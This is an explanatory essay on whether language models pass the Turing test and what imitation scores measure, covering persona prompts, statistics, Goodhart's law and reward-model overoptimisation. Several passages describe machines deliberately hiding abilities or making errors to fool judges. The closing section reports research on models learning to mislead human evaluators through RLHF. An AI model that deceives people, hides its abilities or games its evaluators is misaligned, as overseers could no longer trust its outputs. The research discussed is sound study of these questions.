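Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase (27 per cent of reasons), or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many simply had a feeling. Judges were most accurate when they considered how a witness handled questions, for example by always asking one back, and what the witness didn't know. Turing foresaw that a machine would have to hide its skill at arithmetic. Language models also have to hide their knowledge, since judges did well when they treated ignorance as a sign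 that a witness was human.

### Would more time or better judges have changed the result?

Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered study to test whether five minutes, divided between two conversations, had been too short. It had 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes. Conversations were nearly three times as long, with a median of 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama won 56 per cent. ELIZA won 17 per cent.

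Both language models passed again, since neither fell significantly below chance. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the margins were narrower than in the five-minute games and ask whether they would disappear in even longer games. GPT-5's score can't show whether they would, because both the model and the time limit had changed.

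Llama offers a cleaner comparison because the prompt and recruitment website were the same for both test lengths. Its win rate fell from 65 per cent at five minutes to 56 per cent at fifteen. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it is weak evidence by itself, but ELIZA's win rate fell by a similar amount, from 27 to 17 per cent. The extra time probably helped judges a little, and the hour-long test that Jones and Bergen propose may help them more.

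Time is much less likely to explain why judges in New Zealand caught GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, because Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link there between the length of a game and the judge's accuracy. The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and it was told to make frequent grammatical errors but also to use "formal language", almost the opposite of the slangy persona that succeeded elsewhere. GPT-4o, playing without a persona, lost nearly four-fifths of its five-minute games in San Diego. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature, but their experiment shows only that one older model failed with one prompt.

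The judges were also lay people, as Turing wanted. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably predicted accuracy in any of their three studies. This is only weak evidence against the idea that informed judges would have done better, because participants rated their own knowledge, and someone who knows how a language model works may never have practised questioning one. On the 2023 website, where some people played many times, judges did improve with practice, and those who knew more about language models were more accurate. Jones and Bergen accept that experts, or people who train with feedback, might reliably distinguish models from people.

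The students took part for course credit and the Prolific workers for a fee, and Jones and Bergen leave it to future work to test whether higher stakes would make judges more discerning. The coin-toss calculation rules out the possibility that judges weren't trying at all. It is more plausible that they relied on quick impressions of style, which the persona prompt was well suited to exploit, and would have probed harder for a larger reward. Paying the human witnesses to convince the judge could also lower the machine's win rate, even if the judges stayed the same, because a person who gives bored, one-word answers is easier for a machine to beat.

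### Which version of the test have they passed?

Language models have passed a three-party test in which lay judges who are not rewarded for accuracy exchange typed messages for 5 to 15 minutes with a stranger and a model prompted to adopt a persona. The case is strongest for GPT-4.5, good for GPT-5 and less certain for Llama 3.1.

Passing in this sense means that the judges didn't detect the machine, but the transcripts still contained clues they missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated detectors 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The best detector identified the human conversation 89 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the original judges.

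The verdict also depends on which proposed pass mark one adopts. The easiest is the win rate of at least 30 per cent from Turing's forecast. GPT-4.5 and Llama reached it overall even without a persona, though both fell slightly short in the undergraduate group. Jones and Bergen use chance as the standard, and only the versions with a persona met it in both groups.

Copeland's pass mark is the judges' error rate in the game between the man and the woman, which Temtsin and colleagues also ran. Their judges were wrong in 21 of 37 games (57 per cent), so a machine would need to win about 57 per cent of its games to pass, instead of 50. GPT-4.5 with its persona is well above that figure, and GPT-5 and Llama, at 59 and 56 per cent in the longer games, are very close to it. The comparison is rough because it compares judges in New Zealand with judges in another experiment, and with only 37 games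 the true error rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 72 per cent. Applying Copeland's standard properly would require running both games with the same pool of judges and a model that has a persona prompt.

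## What does an imitation score measure?

On most benchmarks, a system that gets better at the task gets a higher score. An imitation score stops rising once judges can't tell the machine from a person, and it can fall if the machine is noticeably better than people at something. The score also depends on who the judges are and which people the machine is compared with, so a win rate of 73 per cent is harder to interpret than an exam mark of 73.

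### A ceiling at the human level

In Turing's sample exchange, the witness adds two numbers slowly and gets the sum wrong, because instant, perfect arithmetic would reveal a machine.

Suppose four machines take the test and all of them chat convincingly. The first is about as good at mathematics as an ordinary adult. The second can do arithmetic without error, but it slows down and makes a few mistakes on purpose. The third can prove new theorems but hides this ability. All three have a win rate of 50 per cent. The fourth has the same abilities as the third but always answers as well as it can, so judges catch it almost every time and its win rate is close to zero.

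If all four machines answered a mathematics benchmark as well as they could, the first would score lowest and the fourth would tie for the highest score. On the imitation test, the first ties with the third, and the fourth scores lowest. A low win rate can therefore mean that a machine is too weak to pass for a person, or that it visibly performs better than a person could.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford objected that the test leaves no room for "weaker, different, or even stronger forms of intelligence" than the human kind. They described a winning program in the Loebner competition, a contest based on the Turing test, that sometimes deliberately mistyped a word, then backspaced to correct it at human typing speed. They thought the trick was clever but did not think AI research should be about such tricks. They compared disguising a machine's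 inhuman talents to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

The language models that passed needed a similar disguise. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), included the line "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to" and an instruction to keep most replies under five words. The software also delayed each message by about 0.3 seconds per character to mimic typing, so even a 20-character reply usually took seven seconds or more to arrive.

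A machine needs skill to feign ignorance, because it has to know what people typically don't know. But the researchers who wrote the prompt supplied part of that knowledge, and the score doesn't measure the abilities the machine is hiding.

Turing wanted to know whether a machine could match people, and a scale that ends at the human level is adequate for that. That limit becomes a defect when researchers want to compare machines that already match or exceed people.

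### The trouble with finding no difference

A machine passes an imitation test when judges fail to find a difference between it and a person. Hayes and Ford point out that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment that aims to find no difference, because a more careful test might always have found one. A pass may mean that the machine imitates people well, or that the judge didn't know what to ask.

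In Jones and Bergen's games, automated detectors later identified the human far more often than the original judges had. ELIZA's losses showed that the judges could detect a large difference, but not that they would have detected a small one.

How small a difference an experiment can detect depends on the number of games. If a machine's true win rate is p, the number needed to tell it from 50 per cent is roughly

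n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a true win rate of 52 per cent, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.02. Dividing gives about 70, and squaring that gives about 4,900 games. A true win rate of 48 per cent requires the same number. For 45 or 55 per cent the number drops to about 780, and for 40 or 60 per cent to about 190.

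In Jones and Bergen's experiment, Llama with its persona played 108 games against undergraduates. With that many games, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of showing that a machine wins less than half the time only if its true win rate is about 37 per cent or lower. An experiment probably needs somewhat more games than the formula gives, because the formula treats every game as independent and each judge played several.

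Counting "not significantly below 50 per cent" as a pass also makes the test easier to pass with fewer games. In an experiment with 20 games, a machine with a true win rate of 35 per cent would pass about three times in four.

An experimenter can fix the statistical part of this problem by deciding in advance how large a shortfall is negligible, then requiring positive evidence that the machine's shortfall is smaller. If the margin is five points, the experimenter must show that the machine's win rate is above 45 per cent, which takes about 620 games for an 80 per cent chance of success when the true rate is 50 per cent. Llama's result against the undergraduates would not meet that standard. More games would not make up for weak questioning, though, because if judges ask only about the weather, even a thousand games would measure only how well the machine discusses that topic.

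### Win rates above 50 per cent

The result for GPT-4.5 with its persona avoids the null-result problem, because the win rate of 73 per cent was clearly different from 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen describe this as outperforming the human witnesses. They say they know of nobody who has proposed that a machine must outperform humans to pass, but they value outperformance as a stronger statistical test.

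Judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of its games. This is strong evidence that they didn't recognise it as a machine, but also that they could tell it apart from a person. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right that often, so they were responding to a real difference between the witnesses and labelling them the wrong way round.

Psychologists measure this kind of difference with a statistic called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Suppose that each witness gives the judge some impression of humanness, that these impressions vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge picks whichever witness makes the stronger impression. Then d′ is the average impression people make minus the average impression the machine makes. Since both impressions vary, the gap between them in a single game has a standard deviation of √2, and this leads to the formula

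d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Judges were right in 102 of ELIZA's 133 games, or 76.7 per cent, which gives a z of 0.73 and a d′ of 1.03. They were right in only 69 of 254 games with GPT-4.5 using its persona, which gives a z of −0.61 and a d′ of −0.86. The table applies the formula to the combined results from both groups of judges.

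| System | Persona prompt | Judges correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 78.4% | 1.11 |
| ELIZA | n/a | 76.7% | 1.03 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 64.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 61.8% | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 43.7% | −0.22 |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 27.2% | −0.86 |

A machine that judges can't distinguish from a person has a d′ of 0. By that standard, the persona prompt moved GPT-4.5 further from the human witnesses, from 0.53 to −0.86, which is nearly as far from 0 as ELIZA. Llama with its persona is the closest to 0, but partly because its scores from two groups of judges offset each other. Its d′ was 0.16 with the undergraduates and −0.54 with the Prolific workers.

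These values probably understate how different the witnesses seemed to attentive judges, since judges who click at random pull d′ towards 0. The 73 per cent is the more relevant number for fraud, because a victim who finds the machine more convincing than a real person is in more danger. To assess whether a machine behaves just like a person, the relevant measure is how far d′ is from 0.

A win rate above 50 per cent shows that the persona matched the judges' idea of a stranger online better than the actual strangers did, not that the machine is more human than a human. Jones and Bergen argue in the preprint that superficial tricks of style can't be the whole explanation, because in each game the machine has to seem more human than a real person. That doesn't follow, because style could be enough to win if judges decide mainly on style and the human witness has made no special effort with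 theirs.

### The judges and the human witnesses

The same model with nearly the same prompt can get very different scores. Llama with its persona won 45 per cent of its games against undergraduates and 65 per cent against Prolific workers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 400.

The experiment can't show whether the judges or the human witnesses account for the gap. Participants judged some games and were witnesses in others, so changing the participant group changed both. The undergraduates may have been sharper judges, more convincing witnesses, or good at recognising one another. Having students judge games in which the human witness is a Prolific worker, and the reverse, would help to separate these explanations. Until someone does that, Llama's win rate will be hard to interpret, because it depends on both the judges and the human witnesses.

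Very different systems can also get nearly the same score. GPT-4o without a persona won 21 per cent of its games and ELIZA won 23 per cent. GPT-4o can write computer programs and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas ELIZA follows a script from the 1960s. ELIZA won some of its games because it didn't sound like an AI, and GPT-4o probably lost many because it sounded like one.

Hayes and Ford complained that an imitation test can detect only complete success, not partial progress. Taken literally, this is wrong, because win rates of 23, 38 and 56 per cent are different results. But the tie between ELIZA and GPT-4o suggests that they were right in practice, because GPT-4o's win rate reflected none of the decades of progress in language technology that separate the two systems.

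Judges' standards also change over time. Hayes and Ford recall that some people found ELIZA quite human when it first appeared, but judges in the Loebner competition instantly rejected programs that reminded them of it. Some of those judges also rated a woman as a machine because she wrote long, informative, well-constructed paragraphs. As people learn a machine's habits, it can win less often even if it hasn't changed, and a person who writes as they always have can start to look artificial. Comparing win rates from different years is therefore risky.

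*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the imitation game "a test of the gullibility of the observer". That description fits a two-party test better than a three-party one, because gullibility alone doesn't give a three-party judge a reason to reject the person. The three-party score depends more on what judges believe people and machines are like, and on how well the machine fits those beliefs.

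### Imitation and performance across six tasks

Machines can imitate more than conversation. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared people and machines on three language tasks and three vision tasks. They collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges.

The language tasks were captioning an image, giving the first word that a cue word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The vision tasks were naming the main colour in an image, listing objects in it, and looking at it, which for a machine meant predicting where a person's eyes would move. In the main tests, judges saw one answer at a time and said whether it came from a person or a machine. They couldn't ask questions, and in the conversation task they read a finished transcript, usually of 24 messages.

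Zhang and colleagues' imitation detectability score is the average of the proportion of human answers that judges recognised as human and the proportion of machine answers they recognised as machine-made. A score of 1 means the judges were always right, and guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the results for human judges and for AI judges that the researchers trained on labelled examples. The averages for the vision tasks and the AI judges were calculated from the published proportions.

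| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Detectability, human judges | Detectability, trained AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Colour naming | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | Lower than human judges |
| Object naming | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

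Human judges did only slightly better than chance on every task. The AI judges did better than people on five of the six tasks, so the answers contained differences that people missed. Training explains part of this advantage. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave people a few examples with feedback. When the AI judges were given equally few examples, they did worse than people on captions and about as well on conversation.

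A score near 0.5 can also occur if judges call everything human or answer at random. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by planting obviously artificial answers, such as captions that consisted of one repeated word. On average, judges caught more than three-quarters of the planted answers. In the eye-movement task, however, they caught 82 per cent of absurd patterns, such as a gaze fixed on one random point, but only half of the patterns that belonged to a different image. If judges can't tell which picture a person was looking at, their failure to spot a machine is weak evidence that it imitates human attention well.

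The format made an even bigger difference, and reading a transcript is evidently a different test from asking questions live. In a live three-party version with GPT-3.5 Turbo, human judges asked their own questions and identified the machine every time. The model sometimes gave itself away by saying that it was an AI and couldn't discuss a topic. The researchers then ran 188 more trials with a Llama 3 model whose safeguards they had disabled. Judges made some mistakes in these trials, but they did better as conversations grew longer.

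Scores also depended on who was judging. A group of 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other people did, though they were no better at recognising human ones. Neither gender nor education made a significant difference. Feedback during a short training phase helped slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues report that the ability to imitate people correlated only minimally with conventional measures of AI performance. This is the most direct evidence on whether an imitation score measures ability, but although the study was large, the researchers made this comparison only for image captions. They compared the detectability of nine captioning systems with the systems' BLEU and CIDEr scores, two standard measures of how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same image.

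The systems ranked differently by captioning score than by how well they passed for human. GIT, for example, had a higher captioning score than BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Other pairs had different captioning scores but were about equally easy to detect as machines.

With only nine systems, however, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.66. BLEU and CIDEr are also poor measures of intelligence, since an accurate caption in unusual words can score low. The result supports the modest claim that seeming human and scoring well on these metrics are different things. It doesn't establish that imitation is unrelated to reasoning, knowledge or general ability, which the comparison didn't measure.

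On tasks where people make predictable mistakes, an imitation score will probably differ from accuracy, because a perfect imitator has to make those mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a partly hidden dog that people mistake for a wolf. A machine that calls it a wolf imitates people better than one that correctly calls it a dog.

The study also produced detectability scores below 0.5, the score that guessing would give. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested on all six tasks, scored between 0.44 and 0.56, with its lowest score in object naming. As with GPT-4.5's win rate, a score past the point of perfect imitation would mean that judges mislabelled the answers, not that the machine had become a better imitator.

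### From behaviour to intelligence

Philosophers make the more basic objection that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, because two systems can behave the same way for entirely different reasons. This objection would stand even if every judge were an expert and every experiment had 5,000 games.

Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass an imitation test without being intelligent. He imagined one that stores a vast table of conversations, in which programmers have worked out a sensible reply to everything a judge could type within the time limit. The machine just looks up the next line, so any intelligence its replies display belongs to the programmers. John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is about understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside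 receive fluent answers, but the person inside doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the program's answers are.

Both arguments are effective against defining intelligence as the ability to pass, but less so against treating a pass as evidence of intelligence. Block's machine is possible in principle, but nobody could store enough conversations to build it. Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games typically sent each witness about four messages. If each message had ten words, with a hundred plausible choices for each word, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of four messages, roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that passes must therefore do something other than look up stored conversations.

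Searle's argument, if it works, applies to every test of behaviour, including mathematics exams and programming benchmarks. It therefore gives no reason to replace the imitation test with one of those.

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* describes the test as one piece of evidence among many about chatbots' intelligence. Jones and Bergen likewise say that no single test could be decisive, and they call this one a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence.

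The strength of a pass as evidence of intelligence depends on how often a machine without intelligence would pass. In 1950 it was reasonable to assume that this would almost never happen, because nobody knew how a machine could sustain a convincing conversation without intelligence. Language models weaken that assumption, even though they work nothing like Block's lookup table. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they might acquire the manner of human conversation without the processes that produce it in people. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes the related point that a system can reach humanlike judgments through internal representations that are not humanlike.

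A system that passes by drawing on familiar conversations might still be intelligent in its own way, but small talk is a poor way to find out. A pass would be better evidence of intelligence if judges set problems that the human witnesses could solve but the machine could not answer from such conversations.

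## What happens when systems are built to win over judges?

A win rate is weaker evidence of general ability when the system was designed to win. Early conversation programs that did well in contests could do almost nothing except keep a judge unsure whether they were human. Today's language models can do far more, but the researchers who tested them also chose instructions that worked well on the judges. Developers apply a related pressure when they train chatbots on human approval.

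All of these are cases of Goodhart's law. The remedy depends on how the link between a proxy and its goal breaks, which the law doesn't explain. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who has a goal, G, but can observe only a measurement, M. They set a threshold and keep whatever scores above it. In an imitation test, M is the win rate and G is whatever the organiser hopes the win rate indicates, such as resemblance to a person or general intelligence.

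*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If M is G plus a random error, whatever gets the highest score probably has a high G, but it probably also had a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, which selects for good players but also for people who are merely tall. When G and the error both follow a normal curve and the error averages zero, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reduces to

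expected G = average + (M − average) × V_G / (V_G + V_error)

Here V_G and V_error are the variances of the goal and the error. Suppose a team tests many chatbots whose true win rates average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each plays 40 games, so the random error in its score has a standard deviation of about 8 points. The fraction at the end is about 0.29, so a chatbot that scores 67 per cent has an expected true win rate of only 55 per cent.

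With noise of this kind, the top scorer tends to be worse than its score suggests, but choosing it is still better than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that this advantage depends on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough, pushing the measurement higher can fail to advance the goal, or even harm it.

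*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The win rate similarly fails above 50 per cent, where judges are detecting a difference between the machine and people but mislabelling it. An engineer who keeps raising the win rate past that point is therefore making the machine less like the people it plays against.

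*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a sign of the goal without affecting the goal. A teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the class average without teaching the pupils anything. In an imitation test, slow replies and typing errors are signs of a human witness because people type by hand and have limited attention. A programmer can add a delay and a few misspellings to any program, which breaks the link between these signs and their original causes.

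*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The organiser of an imitation contest may want progress in AI, while an entrant may just want the prize. If an easy disguise wins more votes than a better model of language, the entrant has good reason to work on the disguise.

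The mechanisms often occur together, but a safeguard against one can be useless against another. For example, testing the winning chatbot again with new judges removes the luck from its score, but a typing delay will fool the new judges as easily as the old ones.

### Programs with a good excuse

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT and described it in 1966. He did not build it for a contest. Its best-known script makes it talk like a psychotherapist. The program looks for keywords in the user's text, picks the highest-ranked one, and matches the sentence against a pattern attached to that word. It then swaps the pronouns and fits part of the sentence into a ready-made reply. When a user wrote "my boyfriend made me come here," ELIZA replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here." If it finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to something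 the user mentioned earlier.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can show almost no knowledge of the world without seeming ignorant. Users would then credit the program with intelligence it lacked. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats.

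PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby developed at Stanford in the early 1970s, simulated a patient, a man with paranoid delusions about gangsters. The program tracked levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which rose when the interviewer touched on a sensitive subject. Higher levels made its replies more hostile or evasive. Colby sent psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and they could tell them apart no better than chance.

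Colby gave his program a paranoid persona to test a theory of paranoia, but the persona also made the test much easier to pass. Suppose that half of all programs dodge a simple question but only 5 per cent of ordinary people do. A dodge then multiplies the odds that the witness is a program by ten. If the human witnesses are paranoid patients and half of them dodge the question too, a dodge leaves the odds unchanged. Weizenbaum made the point more cruelly in a 1974 letter that proposed simulating an autistic patient with a machine that never responded.

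In 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner began funding an annual contest, the Loebner Prize, which offered $100,000 for a program that fully passed and a smaller award each year for the most humanlike entry. To give the programs a chance, the organisers of the first contest limited each conversation to one topic and told judges not to use "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, a program in the tradition of ELIZA, won with the topic "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a person.

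In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (1994) objected that whimsy is a manner of talking, not a topic. A program that gives an irrelevant reply has failed to follow the conversation, but when the declared topic is whimsy, the failure looks like wit. Shieber also thought the rules removed what made Turing's test demanding, the judge's freedom to ask about anything in any way.

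His more general complaint was that the prize came too early, when programs were so far from passing that the annual award could only go to whoever had the best tricks. He imagined a yearly prize for flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, when nobody could have built an aeroplane. Contestants would have put springs on their shoes, and whoever had the best springs would have won. The jumps would have got steadily higher without bringing anyone closer to flying.

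The objection seems right about the early contests. The best way to win under the rules had little in common with the best way to advance the science, and a bigger prize would have attracted more people to the winning strategy. The objection applies less clearly once some machines can hold an open-ended conversation, because entrants then have something better than tricks to compete with.

Eugene Goostman, a program by Vladimir Veselov and colleagues, shows that a well-chosen character could still help a program fool judges in 2014. It claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. The character's age excused gaps in his knowledge, and his being foreign excused his clumsy English. At an event that the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London, a third of the 30 judges took the program for a person after five-minute conversations. The organisers announced that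 it had passed the Turing test because it had fooled more than 30 per cent of the judges, the figure implied by Turing's forecast.

When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson later asked the program how many legs a camel has, it answered between two and four, perhaps three. A real 13-year-old from Odessa would know, even if he had trouble saying so in English. The persona gave judges a reason to forgive such mistakes, even though the boy's age and limited English didn't explain them.

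A persona gives a machine less protection when the judge can compare it with a person. If the person answers a simple question plainly and the machine answers it strangely, the judge can compare the two answers. This may be part of why ELIZA, which once impressed people who had nothing to compare it with, loses more than three-quarters of its games in modern three-party tests. GPT-4.5 also used a persona, but it kept winning against human rivals.

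### A bored 19-year-old

The introverted character in the San Diego experiments was 19 years old. The model had to use slang, hide its knowledge, keep its replies very short and leave out full stops.

Like Goostman's age and nationality, this character excuses things that might otherwise look suspicious. It isn't odd for a therapist to keep asking questions, or for a bored teenager to answer most questions in three words. Short replies also give the judge little evidence. Each witness typically sent about four replies in a five-minute game, so if GPT-4.5 kept to its limit of about five words per reply, many judges decided based on about twenty words from the machine. Even in a 15-minute game, the total would be only about 55.

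Before the main experiment, Jones and Bergen ran an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models, and they took forward the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 because these performed best. Selecting the best performers is ordinary practice in engineering, but their scores may partly reflect luck. Five prompts and seven models make up to 35 combinations. If all 35 had a true win rate of 50 per cent and each played 40 games, the highest score would average about 67 per cent.

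The main results don't have this problem because they come from new games with new participants. Luck in the exploratory study could not have carried over to the undergraduates, the Prolific workers, or a third group in the 15-minute test. GPT-5, which did not exist when the researchers chose the prompt, also passed with it.

Fresh samples rule out a merely lucky choice, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. They can't show that the prompt worked by making the machine more capable or more like people in general. The researchers selected a prompt that appealed to judges of a certain kind, then tested it on judges of much the same kind, so the test fairly measures whether the machine can fool such people but reveals little about what else it can do.

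### What does the gain from the prompt measure?

GPT-4.5 and Llama did about equally well without the persona prompt. The prompt multiplied GPT-4.5's odds of winning by 4.9 but Llama's by only 2.1. If the games were independent, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

The prompt's tricks alone were therefore not enough, or both models would have gained about equally. GPT-4.5 was better at carrying out the instructions. It had to stay in character whatever the judge asked, which a program like ELIZA couldn't have done with any script. This is a real and fairly general ability, similar to how an actor follows a director's notes.

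People wrote the notes, however. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take. The plain prompt gave the models the goal but not the discovery that an indifferent teenager who doesn't punctuate is more convincing than a friendly, articulate adult. The researchers supplied that discovery, so the model's win rate partly reflects their work.

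The gain is also probably larger than a typical model of the time would have shown, because the exploratory study selected the two models that did best with this sort of prompt.

Jones and Bergen argue that it isn't worth trying to separate the model from its prompt. Every AI system needs instructions of some kind, they say, and developers could fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, until it behaved like the 19-year-old without a prompt. They don't think this would substantively change the conclusions, so they see no reason to treat a prompt as less legitimate than training.

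Jones and Bergen's argument works if the question is whether a given system can pass. A fraudster can write a prompt as easily as a researcher can, and where the idea came from makes no difference to the victim. The argument works less well if a pass is supposed to be evidence of intelligence. Fine-tuning would move the human contribution from the prompt to the training examples, where it would be harder to see, but somebody would still have worked out what judges look for. A model that came up with the same persona from the plain prompt would have shown an ability that GPT-4.5 and Llama did not. Jones and Bergen come close to accepting this in the published paper, where they call the failure on the plain prompt "nevertheless significant".

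The difference between GPT-4.5 and Llama shows that something besides the prompt mattered, which gives some support to Jones and Bergen's claim that simple tricks alone can't beat a human rival. But nobody had prepared the human witnesses by testing five ways for them to present themselves and telling them to use the best one. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if also told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

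An easy experiment would be to test GPT-4.5 against people coached to play the same character. If its win rate fell to about 50 per cent, its advantage over ordinary witnesses would have come from the character, not from greater skill at playing it. A second experiment could remove the prompt's instructions one at a time. If most of GPT-4.5's 37-point gain disappeared when the model was free to use full stops, the test would mainly be measuring punctuation. If the gain disappeared only when the model stopped hiding its knowledge, that would support Turing's guess that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Jones and Bergen call for more work on which features of a prompt matter. Until somebody does it, we can't separate the effects of the model's acting ability, the prompt's directions and the judges' habits.

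### Too much of a good score

The researchers in San Diego tried a handful of prompts. Companies that train chatbots go much further in tailoring their systems to human judgement, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick which of two answers they prefer, and a separate program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

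The reward model is a proxy for human judges, and optimising too hard against it can make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 with language models from the GPT-3 family. Paying people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its preferences, then optimised answers against these smaller models while tracking the gold score.

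One method was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks its favourite. The gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers from what the model would ordinarily write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The term αd is the benefit of choosing higher-scoring answers, and βd² is the damage from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The damage starts small but grows faster than the benefit.

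Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1. The gold score is 1.6 when d = 2 and reaches its maximum of 2.5 when d = 5. It falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the answers are no better than before optimisation began. Beyond that they are worse. The reward model's score can keep rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

These values illustrate the shape of the curve and don't come from the experiments. For best-of-n sampling, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. The largest run compared 60,000 answers, which gives a d of about 3.2. Reaching a d of 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the larger run. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, they found a different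 curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

A better judge delays the damage. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. In the example above, halving β would move the peak from 5 to 10 and double its height. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues link the two parts of their formula to Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. They attribute the shortfall in α mainly to noise, the regressional mechanism. They attribute β mostly to the extremal mechanism, because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

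Under simplifying assumptions, if a developer collects new human judgements and retrains the reward model at k evenly spaced stages, the final gold score in reinforcement learning rises by βd ln k. The new data corrects mistakes that appeared only after the answers had changed, but leaves the effect of α unchanged. An imitation test similarly needs new judges who have met the current machines, because people who know only the previous generation will look for the wrong signs.

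The "gold" judge was a program, so the experiments leave out an important source of error, the mistakes people make about what they are judging. A chatbot could learn to exploit those mistakes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger systems.

### Do chatbots learn to mislead their judges?

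Two years later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups earned more if they were right.

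The researchers compared each model before and after training on a reward meant to resemble human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

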